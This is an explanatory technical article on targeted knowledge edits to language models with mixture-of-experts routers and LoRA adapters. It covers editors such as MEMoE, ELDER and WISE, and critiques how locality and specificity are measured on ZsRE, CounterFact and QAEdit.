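# Mixture-of-experts and LoRA adapters for targeted model edits, and how the number of experts affects edit specificity

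## What a targeted edit is, and how experts and adapters work

A targeted edit changes a language model's answer to a chosen question, and to rewordings of it, and should leave the model's other answers unchanged. People usually make one to correct a fact that has gone out of date or that the model originally got wrong. Retraining a large model to fix a single answer costs far too much. One family of editing methods keeps the original weights frozen, stores each change in a small added module, and uses a component called a router to select which inputs reach which module.

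### One edit and three scores

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edited GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that its answers would place the physicist Pierre Curie's work in medicine. They chose a falsehood because an edit towards an answer the model already rates as likely is too easy a test. After plain fine-tuning (further training on the new answer), the model described Curie as a physician across various wordings of the prompt, as intended. After edits with KE and MEND, which use an auxiliary network to predict the weight changes, it described him as a doctor or a physicist depending on the wording. It also described Robert Millikan, a different physicist whom the edit did not target, as a medical scientist.

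*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an edit that replaces Donald Trump with Joe Biden as president of the United States. After the edit, the model should answer "Who is the current president of the US?" with "Joe Biden", and it should still answer a question about the president of France with "Emmanuel Macron". *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "editing scope" for the inputs that an edit should affect.

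Three scores measure how well an edit keeps to that scope. Write $f(x)$ for the original model's top answer to a prompt $x$, and $f'(x)$ for the edited model's. In the notation of Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, lightly simplified:

$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim I}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=y\}$$

$$\text{Generality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=y\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\,\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=f(x)\}$$

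Here $I$ is the set of edited prompts with their new answers $y$, $N$ is the set of paraphrases with the same new answers, and $O$ is a set of prompts outside the scope. The bracket equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, generality is the share of paraphrases that get it, and locality (called "specificity" in some papers) is the share of outside prompts whose answer is unchanged.

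Locality measures whether an edit leaves the model's unrelated answers unchanged, regardless of whether they are correct. GPT-2 XL wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer before the edit to Curie, and a perfectly local edit would keep that mistake. Researchers disagree about how much a score on a limited set of prompts outside the edit's scope shows about the rest of a model's behaviour.

### Two datasets, and two ways of making many edits

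Two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, recur throughout the literature. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset behind ZsRE, which was built for systems that extract facts from text. Crowd workers wrote question templates such as "What did x do for a living?", and 1,192 templates covering 120 relations passed checking. Editing researchers kept the questions, dropped the accompanying sentences, and paraphrased each question by machine-translating it into another language and back. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact themselves. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement about a real subject, paraphrases, and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true.

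Wang and Li print one item from each:

| | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | What is Barbara Legrand's position on the field while playing football? | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is |
| Change of answer | midfielder to defender | French to English |
| Paraphrase | What is Barbara Legrand's position on the field during the football match? | Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of |
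| Outside prompt | who played donna in 2 pints of lager | Michel Rocard is a native speaker of |

The outside prompt in ZsRE is about a television series, which is unrelated to football. The one in CounterFact is about another French speaker, so it will reveal an edit that makes "English" likelier after any question about a mother tongue. When Meng and colleagues compared editors on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated facts stayed between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent for every editor, against 24.2 for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbours, the same editors scored between 5.5 and 75.4, against 78.1 before editing. A high locality score on ZsRE is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on CounterFact.

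Models usually need more than one correction. Batch editing makes all the corrections in one training run. Sequential editing makes them one group after another without resetting the model, which is tested only at the end. Wang and Li used both methods. They made edits in batches of 30, restoring the original model after each batch, and then made 1,000 edits in groups of ten without restoring it. Sequential editing is harder. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) warns that the model can lose earlier edits and general abilities. Researchers call a severe loss of general abilities model collapse. In the paper's November 2026 comparison on CounterFact with LLaMA3-8B, sequential editing still performed worse than batch editing.

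### Feed-forward layers, experts and low-rank adapters

Editors mostly work on one part of the network. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, splits text into tokens and carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token by itself:

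$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,z)$$

The input $z$ is the token's normalised hidden state. The matrix $W_{fc}$ maps it to a longer vector, the function $\sigma$ suppresses the negative entries, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the original length. A common interpretation treats the two matrices as a memory, in which the output of the first is a key (roughly, "this is about Pierre Curie") and the second returns the value stored under that key.

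Meng and colleagues looked for where facts enter the computation in GPT-2 XL. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal values. They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and restored single values from the clean run to see which ones made the right answer more likely again. Averaged over 1,000 statements, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The effect peaked in the middle layers.

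This is a good reason to start with feed-forward layers, but it does not show that an edit has to go there. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B, one at a time, and got near-perfect reliability at almost all of them, including those in attention. Location mattered more for side effects, and changing a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer did the least harm to general abilities.

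A mixture-of-experts layer puts several networks, the experts, where an ordinary model has one, and adds a router that scores them for each input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, set out the form that editors have borrowed:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x), \qquad G(x)=\text{softmax}(\text{TopK}(xW_g,\,k))$$

The trainable matrix $W_g$ turns the input into one score per expert. Shazeer and colleagues also add random noise to the scores, which helps spread inputs across the experts. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights sum to one and every expert outside the top $k$ gets a weight of exactly zero. For example, if four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and $k=2$, the output is 0.73 times the first expert's output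 plus 0.27 times the second's, and the other two need no computation. With $k=1$, only the highest-scoring expert is used, which is the maximum rule.

Shazeer and colleagues wanted to make models larger without a matching increase in computation. Their largest low-computation language model had 4,096 experts, used four of them for each input, and reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) 24 per cent lower than models needing about the same computation. Editing uses the mixture-of-experts layer for a different purpose. Experts with separate parameters can hold separate edits.

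Such an expert can be very small. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and to train only a low-rank correction beside it:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns (this $k$ is unrelated to the one in top-k), then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is zero before training. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A feed-forward matrix in LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, measures 4,096 by 11,008 and holds 45,088,768 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for this matrix holds 8 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 120,832 numbers, about 0.27 per cent as many.

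After training, an engineer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the adapter doesn't slow the model down. Hu and colleagues point out that one can also keep the two separate and choose an adapter for each input, as routed editors do. The adapter is then a bypass, a module that runs beside a frozen layer and adds its output to that layer's output.

### Editing without a router

Every input $x$ passes through $A$ and $B$, so the LoRA correction $BAx$ that moves Curie into medicine also adds something to the computation about Millikan. Plain fine-tuning has the same defect, even after a single edit. On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, Meng and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring prompts on which the true answer stayed more probable than the newly inserted one. Fine-tuning cut this share from 83.0 to 10.3 per cent. Capping how far any weight could move raised it to 78.6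 per cent, but the edit then held on only 47.9 per cent of paraphrases, down from 96.6 per cent without the cap.

With a thousand edits in sequence, little survives. These are the 2024 results of Wang and Li for LLaMA2-7B on ZsRE, in per cent, where FT-L is fine-tuning of a single feed-forward layer and the LoRA adapters have rank 8:

| Method and setting | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
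| FT-L, batches of 30 with resets | 14.19 | 13.07 | 70.16 |
| FT-L, 1,000 edits without resets | 2.33 | 1.59 | 6.67 |
| LoRA, batches of 30 with resets | 25.32 | 23.15 | 52.01 |
| LoRA, 1,000 edits without resets | 0.35 | 1.89 | 0.07 |

A locality of 0.07 means that fewer than one in a thousand answers outside the edits' scope stayed the same. The model also lost the edits themselves. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MELO*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which each new group of edits retrains the same two matrices and overwrites what earlier groups stored there.

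The exact numbers depend on the set-up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ELDER*, also made 1,000 sequential ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B and measured a reliability of 10.70 for LoRA and 32.21 for FT-L. Both scores are low but well above Wang and Li's figures. The model's average score on eight general-ability tasks, from arithmetic to summarisation, fell from 32.1 to 5.9 with LoRA and to 25.2 with FT-L.

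Some of this failure came from poor training practice. Yang and colleagues noticed that editing researchers had been training on each edit until the model memorised it before moving to the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes over the whole set many times. Switching to the ordinary procedure on LLaMA3-8B raised the reliability of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from under 9 per cent to over 90 on both datasets. Their own method, LocFT-BF, which also used larger training batches and a better choice of layer, still had a reliability near 99 per cent after 3,000 edits. The model's score for general abilities barely moved, from 57.26 to 57.13 on CounterFact, but Yang and colleagues did not report locality.

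In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) report that LocFT-BF had a reliability of 99.77 and a locality of 1.87 after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. (Their measure of general abilities also fell, from 62.11 to 41.92, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result.) They call the test sequential, but they trained LocFT-BF on all the edits together, so the order of the edits cannot explain the low locality. They attribute it to the training objective. The standard loss falls whenever the new answer becomes more probable, whether its own score rises or the scores of all the alternatives fall, and it keeps falling long after the new answer is likely enough. Their method stops raising the new answer's probability at a set level and penalises changes among the alternatives. This raised locality to 44.75, which means more than half of the neighbouring answers still changed, and it lowered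 generality from 55.83 to 47.37.

Sequential editing can also be made less damaging without routing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the loss of general abilities to damage along the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, those along which a matrix stretches its input most. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' ability through as many as 20,000 edits. Unlike a better loss function, however, routing can guarantee that the output for some inputs is exactly the original model's, because no added module acts on them. Wang and Li's routed editor scored 99.70 for locality in the sequential test where LoRA scored 0.07.

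### Whether to act, which expert acts, what to train

How useful the guarantee is depends on how well the inputs are selected. Every routed editor therefore needs a rule for whether any added module should act on an input (a test called a scope gate), which expert or adapter acts if one does, and which parameters each new edit may train.

Yu and colleagues answer all three with stored examples. MELO records the hidden state of each edited prompt and groups similar ones into clusters, each with a radius. If a new input falls outside the radius of the nearest cluster, the adapter's matrices are set to zero and the original model's output is unchanged. If it falls inside, MELO applies the LoRA block indexed by the closest stored prompt. Each batch of edits trains only its own block, so later batches cannot overwrite earlier blocks, but the number of blocks grows with every batch.

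ELDER instead uses a fixed number of adapters, so the editor stays the same size however many edits arrive. Li and colleagues place four LoRA adapters in each of six layers, and a trained router mixes the two with the highest scores. The gate compares the adapters the router picks for an input with those recorded for past edits, and falls back on the original model when the two sets differ too much. The drawback is that each new edit trains adapters that earlier edits also depend on.

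## What counts as unchanged behaviour, and how it is measured

Researchers use "locality" and "specificity" for at least four measurements: agreement with the unedited model on unrelated prompts, performance on a standard dataset, answers about similar subjects, and scores on general tasks. An editing method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four measurements under one name

The locality formula given earlier, which Wang and Li use for MEMoE, measures agreement between the model's answers before and after editing. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024), a successor to MEMoE for edits that arrive in sequence, uses the same definition. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the result depends heavily on which prompts the researchers choose. If none of the prompts are closely related to the edits, a model can score perfectly even when the edits have damaged its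 answers to closely related prompts. Agreement also ignores shifts in probability that leave the top answer in place, so a model whose confidence in an answer drops from 90 to 51 per cent counts as unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also define locality as agreement when they set out the requirements for MELO, but they measure task performance. Their three locality figures are the accuracy of a classifier of US Supreme Court documents (0.96), an F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, on the question set Natural Questions (0.72), and the perplexity of GPT2-XL on web text (17.45). The 60-million-parameter model they edited may have got many of the Natural Questions items wrong before editing, so the 0.72 does not mean that 28 per cent of answers changed. Their comparison gives no score for the unedited model, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall the edits caused.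 Accuracy also misses changes that cancel out, because a model that loses ten right answers and gains ten others scores the same as before.

CounterFact includes prompts about neighbouring subjects, where an edit is most likely to spill over. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual scoring with an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's job from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The edit passes if, when asked where Mike, who also works at the Illinois institute, is employed, the model still rates "Illinois Institute of Technology" as more probable than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". This test misses other kinds of damage, because the edit still passes if the model now rates Stanford as the most probable answer for Mike, as long as Illinois stays ahead of Massachusetts.

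*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* widened the test to eight tasks: arithmetic word problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, questions with and without a supporting passage, choosing the next line of a dialogue, summarisation, finding names in text, and classifying sentiment. A single edit with KN, which alters individual neurons, brought the scores on all eight close to zero. Li and colleagues used the same tasks instead of locality to test ELDER. They call locality "limited in scope" because it covers a narrow range of data and simple question answering, which they say can inflate results.

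These are their average scores on the eight tasks after 1,000 sequential edits. GRACE replaces hidden states with stored ones for inputs close to an edit, SERAC sends such inputs to a separate model, and ROME rewrites a feed-forward matrix directly.

| | LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, ZsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
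| GRACE | 32.7 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| ELDER | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| SERAC | 32.0 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| MELO | 29.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| FT-L | 25.2 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| ROME | 6.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The gap between the editors that badly damage the model and those that don't is very large, but the differences among the top four are too small to mean much. On GPT2-XL, the printed averages for GRACE and the unedited model differ by 0.1 even though their eight separate scores are identical.

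The averages also hide changes that cancel out. On LLaMA2-7B after the ZsRE edits, ELDER's score for finding names fell from 14.7 to 9.7, while its score for sentiment rose from 52.6 to 57.7. Both are departures from the original model. The average size of the change across the eight tasks, ignoring direction, was 0.3 points for SERAC, 1.2 for GRACE, 1.8 for ELDER and 2.2 for MELO, which is quite different from the order in the table. Changes of five points suggest that some task prompts got past ELDER's gate.

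The tasks are a crude way to detect damage to a model of this size. Unedited LLaMA2-7B scored 52.6 on a two-way sentiment test and 22.8 on a dialogue test with four options, about what guessing would give. An edit can hardly lower these scores unless the model stops producing valid answers, as presumably happened when LoRA scored 0.8 on sentiment after the CounterFact edits.

### Which answers should change

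All of these measurements depend on first deciding which answers should stay the same. That decision is trivial when the subjects are unrelated, such as a television series and a footballer, but it gets harder as the questions get closer to the edit.

Changing where Humphrey works should normally not affect answers about the same relation for a different person, such as where Mike works. Positions that only one person can hold are an exception. If an edit replaces Donald Trump with Joe Biden as president, the answer to "What office does Donald Trump hold?" has to change too, although the edited prompt never asked about Trump. CounterFact's neighbours test the first case, but agreement on unrelated prompts tests neither.

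When an edit changes a fact, answers that follow from that fact should change too. If an edit makes Watts Humphrey work in Massachusetts, the answer to "In which city does Watts Humphrey work?" should change from Chicago to Cambridge, while his place of birth should stay the same. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and the ability to reason with an edited fact portability. An agreement test that included the city question among its outside prompts would penalise the editor for a correct change. Leaving such questions out avoids this mistake, but then an edit that the model can repeat but not reason with will still get full marks for locality.

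The datasets do not consistently distinguish paraphrases of an edited fact from its consequences. In the CounterFact item shown earlier, the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the supposed paraphrase is "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of". This is a different claim, because someone can grow up in France with English as a mother tongue. An editor that changed only the stated fact would therefore score lower on generality. When the new fact is invented, there is often no right answer about which other facts should change too.

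The third case is a long text that mentions the edited subject in passing. Suppose a user pastes in an article about software engineering that names Humphrey once and asks for a summary. The summary should stay the same unless it has to state, from the model's own knowledge, where he works. If the article itself places him in Illinois, the summary should arguably follow the article. Exact agreement is too strict a measure here, because one harmless change of wording makes the whole output count as different. The eight general tasks include summarisation, but of dialogues unrelated to the edits.

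Yu and colleagues' test on biographies comes closest. It uses 238 biographies written by GPT-3, with 1,392 edits to correct errors and 592 accurate passages that should be left alone. The perplexity on the accurate passages was 2.66 for MELO, 10.00 for GRACE and 1,817.3 for LoRA. Perplexity reflects the probability the model assigns to the accurate text, but doesn't show whether the model would write the same biography as before.

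### Scores at the ceiling

In Wang and Li's batch tests, MEMoE's locality was 100.0 on both datasets and both models. In the sequential tests, it was between 98.93 and 99.70. When they raised the batch size from 10 to 1,000 edits, generality fell from 90.12 to 75.70, but locality stayed at 100.0. *LEMoE* shows the same pattern when it compares seven versions of the editor with different routing rules, input representations and edit orderings. Reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 and generality from 0.43 to 0.59, while locality was 1.00 for every version.

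This is a ceiling effect. When every design scores perfectly, the experiment cannot show which is best, or whether they differ at all. The same caution applies to Wang and Li's finding that locality does not vary with the number of experts. On 1,000 outside prompts, scores of 99.7 and 99.9 differ by two answers. Even a perfect score could miss a small change. If an edit changed 0.3 per cent of all outside answers, a random sample of 1,000 would still show no change about one time in twenty.

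The test is not worthless, since in the same paper ROME scored 0.00 and FT-L 0.03 after 1,000 edits. A bypass over frozen weights plainly does less harm than they do. But a perfect score on easy questions may also mean that the router only had an easy distinction to make. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, provide evidence for this, although it wasn't their main concern. They tested WISE, an editor with a router that sends each query either to the original weights or to a second memory that holds the edits. They took edits from ZsRE, from CounterFact, and from QAEdit, their own collection of 19,249 items drawn from three question-answering datasets. These are WISE's locality scores after 1,000 sequential edits, in per cent, with the model generating its answers unaided:

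| Source of the edits | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| CounterFact | 52.2 | 8.1 | 91.2 |
| QAEdit | 18.4 | 0.3 | 10.4 |

QAEdit takes its outside questions from ZsRE's locality set, so the first and last rows differ only in their edits. A likely explanation for the different results is the style of the questions. ZsRE's edited questions come from templates ("What is Barbara Legrand's position on the field…"), whereas its outside questions read like search queries ("who played donna in 2 pints of lager"), so a router can separate the two without recognising any subject matter. Many of QAEdit's edits were also search queries, and style doesn't separate those from the outside questions. If this is right, near-perfect locality on ZsRE is weak evidence of specificity for any routed editor, including those tested only on ZsRE edits.

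An editor that changes nothing also scores 100 per cent on locality, so a locality score means little without the reliability score from the same run. GRACE, for example, kept 100 per cent locality on all three models after the QAEdit edits, but it gave the new answer to only 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the edited questions.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* mainly criticises teacher forcing. A language model normally generates an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct preceding tokens instead. If the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model starts with "Stanford", the tester marks that token wrong but replaces it with "Massachusetts" before the model predicts the next one. "Institute of Technology" is then easy to guess, so the model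 gets most of the marks for an answer it would not have given.

Yang and colleagues used six editors to correct three models' wrong answers to QAEdit questions. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. In a first experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, with one edit at a time, the edited model answered only 38.5 per cent of these questions correctly. The difficulty of the QAEdit questions explains little of this gap, because scores on ZsRE and CounterFact also fell steeply under the same conditions.

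They then looked for the cause on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 of the questions. The table arranges their separate comparisons from the usual test to a realistic one, with each row adding one change to the row above. The figures are reliability in per cent. FT-M is a fine-tuning method related to FT-L, and MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
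|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Short instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model generates its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

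The instruction is only "Please answer the question", but it lowered GRACE's score by more than half. The other four editors lost the most in the last step, when testers stopped cutting each output to the length of the correct answer, and this lowered their scores more than removing teacher forcing did. The cutting had hidden whatever came after the answer. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is correct if cut to two words. Some of the loss may be unrelated to editing, since a model without chat training often runs on after an answer, but the chat model in the study also lost a great deal.

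The usual test conditions also inflate locality scores. After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, average locality across all editors and models was 35.0 per cent with teacher forcing and 21.3 per cent without it. For FT-M on Llama-2-7b-chat, the figures were 42.0 and 7.2 per cent. Average reliability under realistic conditions was 9.3 per cent.

The criticism has begun to change practice. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core test, citing Yang and colleagues, and adds a measure of general capabilities. It attributes the gap to teacher forcing, which corrects the model at every step so that errors never build up. Older results need to be read more carefully. Wang and Li's formulas, for example, compare the model's top answer with a target but don't show whether the model had to generate the whole answer by itself.

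### Measuring the change directly

A different objection, from Liu and colleagues, is that many locality tests compare the edited model with an answer key when they should compare it with the model before the edit. In their test, another model judged that unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct agreed with the key on 33 per cent of 2,000 outside questions from ZsRE. Even where it agreed, its output matched the key word for word only 0.5 per cent of the time, because a chat model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Under teacher forcing, it got 40.6 per cent of tokens right where it knew the answer and 37.6 per cent where it did not. These scores are too close to reveal much about whether an edit has damaged the model's knowledge.

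They propose two replacements. Both look at the model's probabilities for the first token after the question, so no part of the answer is given away. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $p'(t)$ is the edited model's. The second measure is the overlap at $k$, which is the share of the original model's $k$ most likely tokens that are still in the top $k$ after the edit. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of experts a router selects.) If four of the five most likely tokens are still in the top five, the overlap at $k=5$ is 80 per cent.

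To see whether the old and new measures respond to real differences, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT, which has a setting for how strongly to protect other knowledge. MEMIT chooses a change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum pushes the output for each edited fact's key $k_i$ towards the desired value $m_i$. The second penalises any effect on the keys $k_j$ of other facts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct in one batch, at five values of $\lambda$. Three of them show the pattern:

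| | Old answer still beats new one (%) | Same likeliest token (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| $\lambda = 1.5\times10^6$ | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| $\lambda = 1.5\times10^4$ | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| $\lambda = 1.5\times10^2$ | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

With the weakest protection, the most likely first token changed on a quarter of the prompts outside the edit's scope, although the usual comparison shows a drop of only about two points. On ZsRE, token accuracy rose after editing, from 38.5 per cent to as much as 43.4 per cent, while agreement between the original and edited models on the most likely token fell as low as 29.4 per cent.

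Which editor looks best also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on each of two datasets and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 for the old locality measures and 0.82 for the overlap and divergence measures. Token accuracy missed much of the change in WISE, the only one of the ten with a router between old and new memories. After the ZsRE edits, its accuracy on outside questions was 39.3 per cent, against 38.6 for the unedited model, but the two models had the same most likely first token on only 53.1 per cent of those questions. That low agreement is hard to reconcile with the locality of 100 that Yang and colleagues measured for WISE on ZsRE, though they used a different version of Llama 3 and made half as many edits, one at a time.

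The new measures also have problems. A low overlap can exaggerate the harm, because a model that switches from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" changes its first token without losing any knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first token does not capture a whole answer, so the method can't be used for the article summary described above. They also judged the measures partly by how closely they follow MEMIT's penalty, but a penalty on internal changes is only a rough guide to what users would notice.

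Wang and Li's agreement score already compares the edited model with the original, so the complaint about answer keys does not apply to it. It still needs harder prompts and more sensitivity to small shifts. Routed editors can be checked more directly. The divergence is exactly zero when no added module acts, so researchers could report how often a module acts on prompts outside the edits' scope and how much the probabilities change when one does.

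## How a router reads an input and chooses experts: maximum, top-k and mean

How often an added module acts on the wrong input depends on the router, which gives each expert a score for the input and then uses the scores to choose experts. MEMoE (2024) is a useful example to follow in full because Wang and Li tested several versions of both steps.

### A router step by step

MEMoE adds experts to a single layer: layer 16 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 18 in GPT2-XL. The original feed-forward weights $W_0$ stay frozen, and four experts run beside them as a bypass. For each token's vector $x_i$, the layer's output is

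$$h_i = W_0x_i+\lambda\sum_{e=1}^{E}G_e\,W_ex_i$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $W_e$ holds the weights of expert $e$, $G_e$ is that expert's share for this token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole correction. The router computes the shares:

$$G=\text{top}_k\big(\text{softmax}(W_g\,R(x_i)+\epsilon)\big)$$

The routing signal $R(x_i)$ is the information the router receives about the token. The matrix $W_g$ and the random noise $\epsilon$ serve the same purpose as in Shazeer and colleagues' layer, and $\text{top}_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest shares to zero. Wang and Li use $k=1$ in their main experiments.

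The experts' shares depend on whether the router selects the top scores before or after applying the softmax. Shazeer and colleagues select first, whereas MEMoE applies the softmax first. With the scores used earlier (2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0) and $k=2$, Shazeer's order gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. MEMoE's order gives 0.64 and 0.23, because the softmax also assigns shares to the experts that are then discarded. With $k=1$, Shazeer's order always gives the selected expert a share of exactly 1, whatever the scores, so the router cannot learn from the model's errors through that share. MEMoE's order gives the selected expert 0.64, which training can raise or lower.

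These equations always give at least one expert a share above zero, so a question unrelated to any edit still passes through an expert. Its answer stays the same only if the expert's contribution is too weak to change it. The design therefore does not guarantee the near-perfect locality that Wang and Li measured for MEMoE on particular prompts.

For the routing signal, MEMoE relies on the named entities in the input. Given "Who is the president of the United States?", a standard language-processing tool picks out "president" and "United States". MEMoE looks up their vectors in the model's embedding layer, averages them, and joins the result to the token's own vector:

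$$R(x_i)=\text{concat}\big(x_i,\ \text{embed}(x_{\text{anchor}})\big)$$

Every token in the question then carries the same information about the question's subject. A paraphrase usually keeps the names and changes the words around them, so the router should send it to the expert trained on the original question. An extra loss term during training spreads inputs across the experts, so that no single expert ends up with all the edits.

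### What the router should look at

Wang and Li compared this signal with two simpler ones, using batches of 30 ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B. The scores are in per cent:

| Routing signal | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 99.84 | 80.47 | 100.0 |
| Token and whole sentence | 100.0 | 77.14 | 100.0 |
| Token and named entities | 100.0 | 90.30 | 100.0 |

Adding the names raised generality by about ten points, while adding the whole sentence lowered it by three. The paper's explanation is that only a few words in a question carry the relevant knowledge, so a summary of the whole sentence is mostly noise. All three signals scored 100 for locality, so the test doesn't show which best protects unedited answers.

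They also checked whether paraphrases reach the right expert. They sorted the ZsRE edits into five clusters by meaning and drew 50 edits at a time, first evenly from all five clusters and then from fewer and fewer. For each mix they measured consistency in two ways, as the share of paraphrases that reach the expert that handled the edited question and as the share of a cluster's inputs that reach the expert handling most of that cluster.

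| Edits drawn from each cluster | Paraphrase reaches same expert | Cluster reaches same expert | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 73.77 | 63.09 | 88.10 |
| 30, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 76.33 | 69.67 | 90.12 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 84.82 | 79.69 | 94.78 |

Consistency and generality rise together, and Wang and Li suspect that most failed paraphrases went to the wrong expert. The individual failures they looked at fit this. But drawing all the edits from one cluster changes the edits as well as the routing, and a narrower set of edits may be easier to generalise. In the first row, about 26 per cent of paraphrases reached a different expert, but only 12 per cent failed. If both figures count the same prompts, at least 14 per cent of paraphrases reached a different expert and still got the new answer.

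LEMoE, the successor for edits that arrive in sequence, reads the input differently. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens into one vector $\bar{x}$, passes this through a small trained network to get a vector $v$, and compares $v$ with a trained key $k_i$ for each expert. With the indices tidied up, the shares are

$$g_i=\text{top}_k\left(\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot v)}{\sum_j\exp(k_j\cdot v)}\right)$$

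The router does not use the token's own vector, so every token in a question goes to the same expert. Wang and Li also tested other routing signals, using 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B in five groups of 200. Each group had its own expert, and locality was 1.00 throughout.

| Router | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| LEMoE's, reading the whole input (mean) | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| LEMoE's, reading the named entities (mean) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
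| LEMoE's, reading single tokens | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| MEMoE's, reading tokens joined to named entities | 0.72 | 0.48 |

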